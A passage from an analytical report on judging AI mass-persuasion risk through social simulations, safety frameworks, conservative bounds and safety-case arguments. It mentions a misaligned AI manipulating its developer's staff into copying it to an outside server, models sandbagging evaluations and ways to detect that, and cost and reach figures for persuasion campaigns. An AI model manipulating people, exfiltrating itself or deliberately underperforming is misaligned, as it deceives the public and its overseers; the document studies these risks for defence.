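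The conclusion then depends on whether monitoring would prevent three quarters of the loss. It probably would if the manipulation took place in OpenAI's own chat window. It would prevent less for posts on another company's platform, where OpenAI usually can't see the readers. If monitoring prevented only a quarter of the loss, the cut-off would be 6.7%, and the null result would no longer be enough.

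The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, specifies risks they have to assess. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, drew mainly on the Code for its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The template always requires developers to assess four risks: manipulation, cyber attacks, weapons such as biological ones, and loss of control over AI. A developer who follows it can develop or release a model only after judging each of these risks acceptable.

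The template defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". This fits a swarm better than Google's definition, which refers to beliefs that change during interactions with the model. Under the template, developers should also add safety margins for uncertainty, draw out a model's full abilities to avoid underestimating it, and show that their tests are valid outside the laboratory. The last requirement would be hard to meet with a null result from an unvalidated simulation.

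According to the GovAI commentary, OpenAI and Anthropic have published separate frameworks to meet their legal obligations in California and the EU. If OpenAI's separate framework follows the Code, the company has to assess manipulation under it, even though it dropped the subject from its voluntary framework. Outside the EU's rules, developers differ in how they treat manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, has a section on harmful manipulation next to those on weapons and cybersecurity.

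Whether simulation counts as evidence depends on the framework. The Code lists simulations, benchmarks and studies of people as example ways to evaluate a model. It sets no accuracy standard for simulations, and the word could equally mean a staged task for a single model or a simulated society. Google's framework doesn't mention simulation but leaves room for it, since an alert threshold may draw on test results, expert assessments and "other sources of information". However, Google's published conclusions about manipulation are based on experiments with people. OpenAI's revised framework has no pre-release assessment of persuasion to which a simulation could contribute.

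So a developer could probably submit a social simulation under the Code, whether its result was positive or null. None of these frameworks includes a lower validation standard for positive results than for null ones. The asymmetry comes from how people interpret simulations, and regulators who want it in their rules would have to add and justify it.

### Could any result count against the risk?

Critics of the unequal treatment object that it makes claims of risk impossible to refute. Suppose a sceptic simulates a swarm and finds no effect. Someone who believes the risk is real replies that a real swarm would have more accounts. The sceptic adds accounts and still finds no effect. The believer then replies that a real swarm would use a better language model, or choose a more divided country, or keep going for a year. Each reply is reasonable, and some may be correct. But if the believer always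 has another reply, they will hold the same belief whatever the simulations show.

This would also make the positive results useless as evidence, since by the earlier arithmetic a simulation can raise the defender's estimate only if it could also lower it.

The objection doesn't apply to every claim of risk. "Some AI system could one day manipulate some population" is true if it happens once, anywhere, and no finite series of tests can refute it. Such a claim doesn't help a regulator decide about a particular model this year, though being irrefutable doesn't make it false or unscientific. Any claim specific enough to justify restricting that model could be refuted by a test.

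People who argue that the risk is real can therefore answer the objection by saying in advance which result would count against them. For example, they might predict that 1,000 operator accounts run by a named model for 30 simulated days among 10,000 people would lower average trust in the courts by at least 0.2 points out of 10. A drop of less than 0.1 points, averaged over 20 pairs of runs, would count against the claim, and anything in between would be inconclusive. They would also say which tests the simulator has to pass first and how far they would lower their estimate if the result went against them, perhaps from 30% to 12.5%.

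If trust falls by only 0.04 points, the defenders can still propose that 5,000 accounts would succeed, but they have to give up the claim about 1,000 accounts and can't say they meant 5,000 all along. Likewise, if trust falls by 0.3 points, the sceptic can't then object that the simulated people were too gullible, because they should have raised that objection when both sides agreed on the tests.

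Stating in advance what result would refute a claim helps only if that result could realistically occur. Someone who promises to change their mind if trust doesn't move at all in a thousand runs will never have to, because random variation will always move it slightly. Both sides should ask how often the simulator would produce the refuting result if the campaign were harmless. If it almost never would, they need a different test.

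The same discipline should apply to claims of safety, because developers can explain away a positive result much as people who argue that the risk is real explain away a null one. Google allows itself to change an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. According to the Gemini 3 Pro report, the model solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges and reached the alert threshold. Google DeepMind then concluded that the model was below the critical level because it could not complete any of 13 new, more realistic challenges.

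In the other case, which concerned weapons, an earlier model had reached the alert threshold. Google then revised its framework, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the threshold under the new version. The revision may well be better calibrated to real-world harm, as Google DeepMind says, and the company kept its safeguards in place. But readers can check the reasoning much more easily in the cybersecurity case, where a second test produced a second result, than in the weapons case, where the standard changed. For manipulation, Google could avoid this problem by publishing the alert threshold before it tests the next model, stated as how many more people the model would have to persuade than the flashcards do.

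## Simulations built to overstate harm

A developer who doesn't know how easily real people change their minds can assume that they do so very easily, run the simulation, and check whether the harm still stays below the limit. This gives a conservative bound, an estimate designed so that any error overstates the harm. Researchers in program verification call this kind of model an over-approximation. It should include every harm that could occur, and it may also include some that couldn't.

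When a simulation is built to give an upper bound on harm, a null result is stronger evidence than a positive one. If influence stays below the limit even though every assumption favours it, that is strong evidence of safety. A positive result is only weak evidence of danger, because influence may have exceeded the limit solely due to the pessimistic assumptions. A conservative simulation is an extreme version of Simulator A, with many false alarms and, if the researchers built it correctly, almost no misses.

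### How nuclear engineers use pessimism

Nuclear engineers developed this method to decide whether a reactor would survive an accident. D'Auria (2010), in *IAEA SSG-2 Deterministic Safety Analysis for NPP*, explains that early licensing calculations combined pessimistic computer programs with pessimistic inputs, mostly because the physics was hard to model, computers were weak and data were scarce. To model a burst cooling pipe, an engineer might assume the reactor was running at its highest permitted power, coolant was flowing at its lowest permitted rate and a safety pump had failed. If the fuel survived in this calculation, it should also survive milder accidents of the same kind.

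The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now distinguishes four approaches in its safety guide SSG-2, *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019). In this table, a "best estimate" is the engineer's most accurate value, with no deliberate pessimism.

| Approach | Model of the physics | Safety equipment | Starting conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Pessimistic | Pessimistic | Pessimistic |
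| Combined | Best estimate | Pessimistic | Pessimistic |
| Best estimate plus uncertainty | Best estimate | Pessimistic | Best estimate, partly pessimistic |
| Realistic | Best estimate | Best estimate | Best estimate |

Engineers rarely use the fully conservative approach today. It can hide important phenomena, and pessimistic assumptions can cancel each other out. The IAEA advises against it except where scientific knowledge and experimental support are limited, as they are in research on mass persuasion.

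A simulation designed to overstate harm should be tested to confirm that it does. Engineers who call a program conservative should compare it with experiments to show that it predicts worse consequences than actually occur. A persuasion simulator would need the same kind of check. People moved by about 13 points after a conversation with an AI, so simulated people should move by at least 13 after the same conversation.

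A persuasion researcher could also copy the combined approach by making the simulated people as realistic as possible and being pessimistic only about the campaign and the platform. But engineers can do this because they know how far off their physics programs tend to be, and nobody yet knows that about a population simulated with language models.

### Building a bound

The procedure for AI persuasion would have five steps:

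1. List every mechanism that could affect the harm.
2. Mark whether each one raises or lowers it.
3. Set each mechanism at the limit that favours harm.
4. Run the simulation.
5. Compare the result with the risk threshold.

The table applies the first three steps to mechanisms that existing simulations often omit.

| Mechanism | Usual effect on harm | Setting that favours harm |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation feedback (the platform learns to show people more of what they react to) | Raises | Include it, at the strongest level seen on a real platform |
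| Private channels, such as messaging groups | Raises | Include them, and assume that nobody there objects |
| Long relationships with an AI assistant | Raises | Include them, with the trust people give a close friend |
| Attackers who adapt | Raises | Let the attackers see the results and try again |
| Press pick-up | Raises | Assume that major outlets repeat the claim |
| Inattention | Lowers | Leave it out, so that people read everything they see |
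| Forgetting | Lowers | Leave it out |
| Rival messages | Lowers | Leave them out |
| Moderation | Lowers | Leave it out |

The complaint that a simulation leaves too much out therefore applies only to the upper half of the table. If influence fails to spread in a simulation without forgetting or moderation, adding them should make it even less likely to spread.

*IO Factory* already meets some of these conditions. Its simulated people never forget, no moderator deletes anything, and the hidden manager program revises its instructions during the campaign. But Olejnik and colleagues did not design it as an upper bound on harm. Nothing circulates in private messages, and nobody has shown that the rate of belief change is as high as it could realistically be.

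Researchers need evidence to say whether a mechanism increases or reduces harm in a simulation, because the obvious answer can be wrong. In *MOSAIC*, GPT-4o agents shared more false posts when the researchers added an external fact-checker. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, a rival persuader limited the original one's influence but caused many more agents to switch back and forth between positions. When researchers aren't sure of a mechanism's effect, the safest course is to run the simulation with and without it and keep the result that shows more harm.

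### A worked bound

Suppose an AI campaign can reach at most two million people and persuade at most 2% of them. It then gains at most 40,000 converts directly. If each convert persuades at most 0.6 others, those 40,000 gain another 24,000, who gain another 14,400, and so on. The total is

40,000 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + …) = 40,000 / (1 − 0.6) = 100,000

If the risk threshold is one million people persuaded, the campaign persuades only a tenth of that number. These figures are invented, but the calculation shows which one matters most.

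| Others persuaded by each convert, at most | Total persuaded, at most |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100,000 |
| 0.8 | 200,000 |
| 0.9 | 400,000 |
| 0.96 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.98 | 2,000,000 |
| 1 or more | No bound |

Doubling the reach or the share persuaded would double the total, but raising the average number of further people each convert persuades from 0.6 to 0.96 multiplies it by ten. If that number is 1 or above, each group of converts persuades another group at least as large, and nothing in the formula stops the belief from spreading until there is no one left to persuade.

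In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) derive the same kind of expression for language-model agents that decide whether to share a post. If one extra active link in the network leads on average to G′ more, the effect of a small change in how readily agents share is multiplied by 1/(1 − G′), which grows without limit as G′ approaches 1. Nuclear engineers call such a sudden change a cliff-edge effect, and the IAEA asks them to show that no realistic change in the inputs would cause one. A bound with an onward figure of 0.6 passes that test comfortably. A bound with 0.95 also stays under one million, at 800,000, but would exceed that limit if the true figure were only slightly higher.

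The 0.6 also has to be an upper limit for every part of the population. Suppose that 95% of converts persuade 0.57 others each, while the remaining 5% belong to close-knit communities where each convert persuades 1.2 other members. The average is still 0.6, but the belief keeps spreading in those communities until too few people are left to persuade.

### A channel that nobody listed

A bound on harm covers only the channels the modeller lists. A modeller could easily overlook the channel that Olejnik and colleagues call machine-facing exposure. A campaign's posts may turn up in the material that an AI system retrieves, summarises or later trains on, and the system could then repeat the campaign's claims to people who never saw the posts.

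If this added 18 million people to the two million in the example, and the campaign persuaded 2% of them too, there would be 400,000 direct converts and one million in total. The campaign would have to reach ten times as many people as the modeller assumed to cross the threshold.

A channel between people weakens the bound more. If each convert also persuades an average of 0.36 people in private messaging groups, the number of people each convert persuades rises from 0.6 to 0.96, and the total again reaches one million with no increase in the campaign's own reach. If each persuades 0.4 people there, that number reaches 1 and the total has no upper bound.

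The margin between 100,000 and one million gives some protection against surprises, but the formula can't show whether that protection is enough. That depends on how hard people have looked for other channels and how independent they were of the developer.

### A real calculation of reach

Chen and colleagues did a calculation of this type with measured inputs and called it a "bounding exercise". They estimated the cost of persuading American voters with a chatbot, including the cost of getting them to talk to it. They assumed that every 100 conversations would gain five lasting supporters, the gain they measured in their survey experiment five weeks after the conversation. At $2.39 per conversation, each persuaded voter would cost $2.39/0.05, or about $48.

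| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Gain per 100 | Cost per persuaded voter | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, with participants from a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 | $48 | 5,500, if all 110,000 American users took part |
| Chatbot, with advertisements offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 | 57,000, if 130 million adults saw the advertisement |
| Chatbot, with advertisements offering nothing | $3.68 | 5 | $74 | Not estimated |
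| Video advertisements that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 | 21,000 from a month-long campaign |

Cost alone is a poor measure of risk. The survey site is the cheapest method, but it would run out of people after 5,500 converts.

Chen and colleagues' calculation favours the chatbot over advertising because they discounted only the advertisements' effect and used the highest advertising price they had, $50 per thousand views, although Google's own figures were $2.70 to $8.10. These choices bias the comparison, but they are suitable for setting an upper bound on AI's advantage. Even with them, the chatbot was only about twice as cheap as advertising.

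The estimate of 57,000 converts is also partly pessimistic. Chen and colleagues note that a university ran the advertisements, and people tend to respond to universities more than to other sponsors. But they used the effect that remained after five weeks. In the last days before an election, a campaign could rely on the immediate effect of 13 points, which would give about 150,000 converts. If each convert persuaded at most 0.6 others, as in the invented example, the total would be at most about 375,000.

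Even that isn't a bound on AI persuasion in general, because it covers only people who answer an advertisement and have one conversation. Chen and colleagues say that flooding social media might prove cheaper, and that chatbots will very likely persuade more as users come to trust them. They also cite an estimate that the main chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. If one in ten of those users discussed a policy with an assistant that someone had slanted, and 5% of them changed their minds, that would be about 605,000 people persuaded without any advertising. Many of those users live outside the United States, and an assistant they consult for other reasons might persuade fewer of them, but this channel could still matter more than everything in the table, which omits it.

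### When more of an input means less harm

Setting an input to its limit reliably overstates harm only if harm always rises or always falls as that input increases. Keijzer and Mäs's simulation is a counterexample, because its weak bots spread a belief further by posting less.

A modeller can be misled in the same way by the density of a network. Baumann and Starnini built networks of 1,000 agents, each run by a small language model instructed to maximise engagement. They seeded a political post with some of the agents and recorded how many others shared it. Three of their four posts spread more easily when agents had five contacts on average than when they had two. The fourth, about the right to own a gun, spread less easily in the denser network, where it needed about 6% of the agents as starters to reach half the network, compared with about 3% in the sparser one. No single density is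 the worst case for all four posts.

Measuring a different quantity can sometimes restore the steady relationship between exposure and sharing. Among agents with many contacts, the chance of sharing at a given moment did not always rise as more contacts shared. But Baumann and Starnini let agents decide again after each new exposure, so the chance that an agent has shared at least once cannot fall as exposures accumulate. Suppose an agent shares with probability 0.2 after one contact has shared, 0.5 after two and 0.4 after three. The chance that it has shared at least once is 0.2 after the first exposure, 0.6 after the second and 0.76 after the third.

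Pessimistic settings can also offset each other. A modeller might make simulated people share as much as possible so that they pass on the campaign's posts, but they will then share everything else too, and those other posts may push the campaign out of the feed. The IAEA warns of such cancellation in reactor models, and adds that an assumption that is pessimistic early in an accident may not be pessimistic later.

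The worst setting also depends on which harm the researchers measure, so engineers choose pessimistic inputs separately for each safety criterion. *IO Factory* stops every score at zero, so a population that starts with little trust will show only a small loss of trust, even if distrustful people are easier to influence. Starting with such a population makes a finding of harm more likely if the threshold is a final level of trust, but not if it is a drop in trust. Similarly, a population in which everyone is equally easy to persuade may produce the largest average shift but very little polarisation.

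When an input's worst value isn't at either end of its range, researchers have to search for it. Varying one input at a time could miss it, since two changes together may have an effect that neither has alone. Testing ten values for each of five inputs makes 100,000 combinations, far too many to run when a language model plays 10,000 people in each simulation.

Researchers can call the language model less often by measuring how it responds to each situation, storing the probabilities and then drawing from them at random. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, did this for a simple word-choice game and found close agreement with the full simulation. Baumann and Starnini's version also closely reproduced most of their full simulations, though two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than the stored probabilities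 predicted. The method depends on measuring everything the agents respond to, which is much easier when each agent sees one post and two numbers than when it has a memory and a personality.

### When the worst case is too bad to be useful

When every assumption behind a bound is a worst case, any system may look unsafe. Suppose the modeller in the earlier example is unsure about all three inputs, so triples two of them, to six million people reached and 6% persuaded, and uses an onward figure of 0.9. The total is then 360,000/(1 − 0.9), or 3.6 million. This is far above the threshold of one million, but it shows only that the modeller can't use these inputs to rule out the campaign persuading 3.6 million people.

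The worst cases are also unlikely to all occur together. If four independent inputs each have a 5% chance of being as bad as assumed, the chance that all four are that bad is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. Nuclear engineers use the best-estimate-plus-uncertainty approach partly for this reason. They run the program many times, drawing the uncertain inputs from their likely ranges each time, and count how many results exceed the limit. Persuasion researchers could do the same if they knew the likely ranges, but they have little evidence for estimating the range for onward persuasion.

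Engineers may also exclude combinations that cannot physically occur. A modeller applying the same rule might not give one account both a close friend's trust and a celebrity's audience. Excluding this combination seems reasonable for an ordinary social media account, but it is less safe for an AI assistant, which can talk privately with millions of people, some of whom may trust it about as much as they would a friend.

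An uninformative bound can still show what to measure next. In the example with 3.6 million converts, suppose an experiment established that each convert persuades at most 0.6 others, not 0.9. The total would fall to 900,000, below the threshold. Returning only the reach or only the share persuaded to its original value would leave the total at 1.2 million, still above the threshold. The modeller should therefore study onward persuasion first.

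### From a small population to a country

Most language-model populations are tiny compared with a country. Pessimistic inputs don't correct for this, because a group's size can change how it behaves. In Flint and colleagues' game, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words and score points if they match. Over many rounds, the population usually settles on one word. With one pair of words and agents run by GPT-4o, the share of runs that settled on the more successful word rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the population grew.

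A small simulation would raise false alarms about something that never happens in a large one if the less successful word stood for the harmful outcome, and would understate the risk if the more successful word did. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In one case, single agents run by Llama preferred one word, but groups of six or more favoured the other.

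These agents were only trying to match each other, and nobody was trying to manipulate them. *Indirect tipping* (2026) comes closer to simulating a campaign by adding a committed group that promotes a rival convention. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the established convention also varied with population size, but stabilized in large populations. Researchers can therefore run the same campaign with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 agents, and extrapolate only if the result has stopped changing.

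Few have done so for persuasion. Olejnik and colleagues ran *IO Factory* once with 100,000 civilians, but only to show that the program works at that scale. Their evidence about changes in belief comes from the runs with 10,000.

The choice of language model matters as well as the number of agents. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) describes work by De Marzo and colleagues, who found that a population of agents can agree on one opinion only up to a critical size, beyond which the majority's pull on each agent is too weak. The limit was about 50 agents for Llama-3-70B and at least about 1,000 for more capable models. A simulation of the same campaign with 200 agents might therefore fail to reach agreement with Llama-3-70B but reach it with a more capable model.

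Good behaviour in a small group may not carry over to a larger one. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) compares groups of 4 and 64 agents in games about shared costs and resources. In one of the games, Gemini's strategies held up in the small groups but failed catastrophically in the large ones.

Even the number of contacts an agent has can make an extrapolation wrong. In Baumann and Starnini's networks, an agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time. An agent that saw 20 of its 100 contacts share it did so 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. When the researchers gave every agent the response they had measured for an agent with 155 contacts, the prediction failed. The post spread widely from even the smallest starting group on every network when they matched agents by the fraction of contacts who had shared,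 but it hardly spread when they matched them by the number.

Nuclear engineers have a similar problem because they test many accidents on small models of a reactor. The IAEA asks them to identify which phenomena the small model reproduces correctly and to account for the rest separately, using suitably pessimistic assumptions. A simulation of 1,000 people might reproduce how someone reacts to a post but not how a national newspaper decides to report a rumour.

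### What a run of nulls rules out

Chance also limits the bound a simulation can set, because a run with random draws may fail to produce the harm by luck. Suppose influence spreads in none of 13 runs, the number of matched pairs in each of *IO Factory*'s main experiments. If the probability of spread in each run were p, the chance of seeing none in 13 runs would be (1 − p)¹³, which falls to 5% when p is 20.6%. The researchers could say with 95% confidence only that influence spreads in fewer than about 21% of runs.

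| Runs, none with spread | Highest rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 13 | 20.6% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The IAEA's usual standard for the best-estimate-plus-uncertainty approach is 95% confidence that at least 95% of results meet the safety criteria, which takes 59 runs if none fails. A risk threshold for a catastrophe could be far stricter. Researchers would need about 30 million runs with no case of spread to rule out a rate of one in ten million by counting alone.

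Pessimistic inputs make the harm more common in the simulation if it can occur there at all. So if a campaign fails 59 times with every input at its worst plausible value, that is better evidence of safety than 59 failures under average conditions.

But the percentages in the table describe only the simulation. Three thousand runs with the same formula, channels and language model would reduce the uncertainty due to chance from 20.6% to 0.1%, but none would include a channel that nobody had programmed, such as a private messaging group.

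## When a null result can support an inability claim

A developer who wants to use a null result to justify releasing a model has to argue that, because the model didn't persuade simulated people, it can't persuade real ones. Safety researchers have worked out what must be true for test results to support such an inability claim, mostly for cyber attacks and weapons.

### The standard argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who can't walk, or if the robber is in jail. The infant illustrates inability, which doesn't depend on where the robber is, while the jail illustrates what the paper calls control, where the system could cause harm if the developer hadn't restricted it. An inability claim therefore has to hold even if someone removes every restriction, for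 instance by publishing the model for anyone to modify.

They build the argument from six premises:

1. A red team, a group that thinks like attackers, has identified strategies for causing the harm.
2. The red team has designed safe proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them can't carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the tasks even after the developer trains it to do them.
4. This training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
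5. The system will remain unable to do the tasks for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies compared with real attackers.

The third and fourth premises are there because a model may fail a task it could do. It might need a better prompt, or it might be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Training the model on human demonstrations usually helps reveal the ability, but can miss it if the model would do the task differently from the humans.

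The sixth premise is hard to justify because no red team finds every strategy. Attackers may also build better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a margin of safety, which developers can measure with easier versions of each task. If the system fails even the easy versions, a moderate improvement is unlikely to make it dangerous.

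*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this structure to cyber attacks. It starts from risk models that each name an attacker, a method and a target. In its main example, someone with technical knowledge but no security expertise uses an AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. Evaluators measure how well such non-experts and slightly more skilled "cybersecurity apprentices" do without the AI system. The inability claim holds if the system doesn't raise a non-expert's score to the apprentice's level. Developers test at least the easiest attacks, because a system that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.

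Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", ways a step of the argument could fail. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the system does badly on. Since nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance, the template relies on monitoring to catch them after release and on an emergency plan to take the model offline. That could also fail if the harm happens faster than the developer can respond or if the developer is reluctant to withdraw a profitable product.

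### When no single step has to succeed

Proxy tasks suit this kind of cyber attack because an attacker who can't find a weakness can't exploit it. Mass persuasion has no such required step, since it can succeed without changing any particular reader's mind. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their template, which measures whether AI makes attackers more skilled but leaves to future work the attacks that AI makes larger or more frequent.

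*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing framework for manipulation, but it concerns a much smaller group, the employees of the company that built the AI system. The system might manipulate them into helping it copy itself to an outside server, for instance. The paper describes two ways to argue that a system couldn't do this.

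The direct way to support an inability claim is to have the model try to manipulate human participants in realistic scenarios and show that it almost never succeeds. One example of a standard is 99% confidence that the success rate is below 0.1% on each task. If every attempt failed, meeting this standard would take about 4,600 attempts per task, because 0.999⁴⁶⁰³ is about 1%.

The indirect way is to show that the model lacks an ability that manipulation requires. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest three: awareness of its own situation, strategic planning, and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe and want). They consider this argument weaker because it assumes the list covers every way to manipulate someone.

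Neither argument applies well to a whole society. If a campaign reaches 20 million people, a 0.1% success rate means it persuades 20,000 of them, and whether that is harmful depends on what they do and whom they tell. The indirect argument fails because a swarm's human operators can do the planning themselves. They can also make up for a model's weak theory of mind by trying thousands of wordings and keeping the ones that work. Leading models already change people's opinions in conversation more than expert human persuaders do, so they fail the direct test there.

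For mass persuasion, developers would need to replace pass-or-fail tasks with measured quantities, such as a campaign's reach and the number of people each convert goes on to persuade, and show that, taken together, these quantities put the harm below the threshold. A social simulation can help combine the quantities, but the measurements have to come from research on people.

### "The model can't persuade" and "society would absorb it"

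A null result could mean that the model can't persuade people, or that the simulated society would keep its persuasion from doing much damage. Social simulations usually support the second claim. A simulation in which nobody changes their mind conflicts with experiments in which AI persuaded real people, so it isn't a reliable guide to real campaigns. In a simulation that matches those experiments, the AI system persuades individuals. If its influence still doesn't spread, something in the simulated society must have stopped it, such as crowded feeds, forgetting or friends who don't pass the message on.

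A null result doesn't show inability if outside conditions are what stop a capable model from persuading people. Such conditions don't quite fit Clymer and colleagues' idea of control either, because the developer didn't create them and can't maintain them. If a platform changed how it ranks posts, or a scandal made people readier to believe the worst about the courts, a safety claim based on the null result could become false without any change in the model.

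Researchers can find out how much a null result depends on the model by repeating the simulation with a stronger persuader. Suppose messages convince 5% of readers and influence doesn't spread. If it still doesn't spread when they convince 15%, the null result depends mostly on the simulated society and would probably hold if the model were upgraded. If influence spreads at 7%, a better prompt might be enough to change the result. Researchers can test how much the result depends on the society in the same way, for instance by halving the number of rival posts.

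### What a positive control shows

Drug regulators have long had to interpret null results. Suppose a company gives one group of patients a new painkiller and another a placebo, and both groups report the same amount of pain. Either the drug doesn't work, or the trial couldn't have detected the effect of a drug that does, perhaps because patients skipped their pills or were recovering anyway.

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Finding that one treatment is better than another shows that the trial had assay sensitivity, but a null result does not.

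One solution is to add a positive control, a third group that gets a painkiller known to work. If the known painkiller beats the placebo and the new drug doesn't, the failure is probably due to the new drug rather than the trial. If neither beats the placebo, the trial provides little evidence about the new drug. In trials for depression and anxiety, drugs that work often fail to beat a placebo.

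Likewise, a company that wants to show that its drug doesn't cause a certain side effect should ordinarily include a treatment that does. The FDA also warns that researchers who hope to find no difference have less reason to run a careful trial, because many kinds of error hide differences. A developer hoping for a null result from a simulation likewise has less reason to run it carefully.

Regulators accept null results about safety. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat measured with an electrocardiogram, and this can lead to a fatal heart rhythm disturbance. The FDA's *E14 Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005) recommends a dedicated study, usually in healthy volunteers. The study's positive control should lengthen the interval by about 5 milliseconds, close to the level that concerns regulators. A control that lengthened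 it by 50 milliseconds would show only that the study could detect a large effect.

A study counts as negative only if the upper confidence limit for the drug's largest average effect is below 10 milliseconds. For example, if two drugs each lengthen the interval by an estimated 3 milliseconds, one with an upper limit of 7 would pass and one with an upper limit of 12 wouldn't. Where it is safe, companies also test doses well above those patients will take. After a negative study, routine heart monitoring is almost always enough in later trials, but strongly worrying laboratory and animal results can still justify more.

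Since 2015, companies have been able to leave out the positive control if they have data from a high enough multiple of the normal exposure. Simulating 20,000 operator accounts instead of 1,000 wouldn't by itself justify leaving it out of a social simulation, because simulated people who never change their minds would resist either number of accounts.

Simulations need two kinds of positive control. One is a planted effect, such as a manipulator in Storhampton who reliably converts ten voters, which tests the measurement but not whether simulated voters respond as real ones would. The other is a real case with a known effect, which tests the voters' responses. The experiments with AI persuaders provide such a case for a single conversation. Researchers could measure the spread of a belief by having an AI system talk to one member of each household and later asking the other members for their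 opinions. *MOSAIC* shows why such checks matter, since its simulated users didn't reproduce the advantage that false stories had on Twitter.

### Eight conditions

A null result from a social simulation should meet eight conditions before a developer relies on it for an inability claim. Each condition is included because a simulation could meet the other seven and still mislead. The table gives an example of such a simulation for each condition.

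| Condition | What could go wrong if only this condition is missing |
|---|---|
| The claim is narrow | The developer simulates one kind of campaign and declares the model safe for all of them |
| The simulation passes a positive control | The polls are too noisy to detect a shift as large as the threshold |
| Independent critics list the mechanisms | Nobody on the developer's team thinks of private messaging groups |
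| Uncertain inputs favour harm | The true rate of belief change is higher than the modeller's best guess |
| The attacker searches for the best strategy | The simulated operators stick to a plan that real ones would soon abandon |
| Several language models agree | The chosen model happens to play unusually stubborn people |
| The simulated people match real people | Every model plays people who never share a rumour as a joke |
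| The claim has an expiry date, and someone monitors it | A platform changes its feed six months later |

An argument for safety may leave out a threat without its readers noticing, so independent critics matter. Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system and that regulators weigh it alongside the developer's safety case, as in a trial. They cite a similar proposal by Haddon-Cave, who analysed the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft and wanted reviewers to focus on possible failures. For a simulation, the critics should list missing mechanisms before the runs begin, though they may still overlook one. Goemans and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about completeness may be the core challenge for AI safety cases.

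To support an inability claim, researchers have to search for the best strategy about as thoroughly as real attackers would together. Suppose one strategy in 100 works. A team that tries 50 strategies at random has a 61% chance of finding none that work, and a team that tries 300 has a 5% chance. If 1,000 attackers try ten each, they will almost certainly find one that works.

The model that plays the attacker also has to perform as well as it can. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest using a version without the training that makes models refuse harmful requests. To check for sandbagging, evaluators can add random noise to the model's internal parameters. A model that lacks the ability should gradually get worse as noise is added, whereas one that is underperforming deliberately may improve at first.

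In Pohl and colleagues' comparison, language models couldn't predict which comments real people would find convincing, so an attacker that tests its messages on simulated people may discard those that would work best on real ones. It would be safer to set the persuasiveness of messages at the upper end of what has been measured in real people, and to let the attacker search only for the best targets, timing and use of the network.

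The condition that inputs favour harm is compatible with the condition that simulated people match real ones if the simulated people are allowed to be easier to persuade than real people, but not harder.

Agreement between language models is probably the least important of the eight. If a simulation matched people in every relevant situation, it would hardly matter whether other models gave the same results. But researchers can test only a few situations, and disagreement between models can reveal a problem in the untested ones. When the models disagree, the developer should use the result that shows the most harm, not the average.

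The expiry date should allow for changes in both the model and the society. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues include a buffer for a year of expected improvements in prompting and scaffolding, and for some additional training. Once improvements use up the buffer, the developer has to prepare a new case. Societies don't change on a schedule, so the claim should also lapse after certain events, such as a change in how a platform ranks posts.

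Pessimistic assumptions make monitoring easier. If influence fails to spread in a simulation without moderators, the inability claim doesn't depend on moderators, and nobody has to check whether platforms still employ them. Only the restraints the simulation includes need monitoring. Monitoring is less useful for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't take back the copies if the claim stops being true.

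### A narrow claim that could pass

Suppose a country with 30 million voters is holding a referendum, and the developer of a model called M claims that a campaign spending $500,000 in the four weeks before the vote on advertisements inviting people to chat with M could not raise the Yes vote by one percentage point. If everyone votes, that is 300,000 votes.

The claim is narrow enough to test because it specifies the model, method, budget, population, period and effect size. In Chen and colleagues' advertising test, each conversation cost $2.64. To err toward overestimating harm, the developer assumes half that cost, so the budget covers about 380,000 conversations. It also assumes that 25 in every 100 conversations gain a Yes vote, nearly double the 13 in Chen and colleagues' survey experiment, and that nobody changes back before the vote. Under these assumptions, the campaign directly gains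 95,000 votes.

The total number of votes depends on how many others each convert persuades. If each persuades 0.6 others on average, the total is 95,000/(1 − 0.6), or 237,500 votes, which is below the 300,000 threshold. The total reaches the threshold when each convert persuades about 0.68 others.

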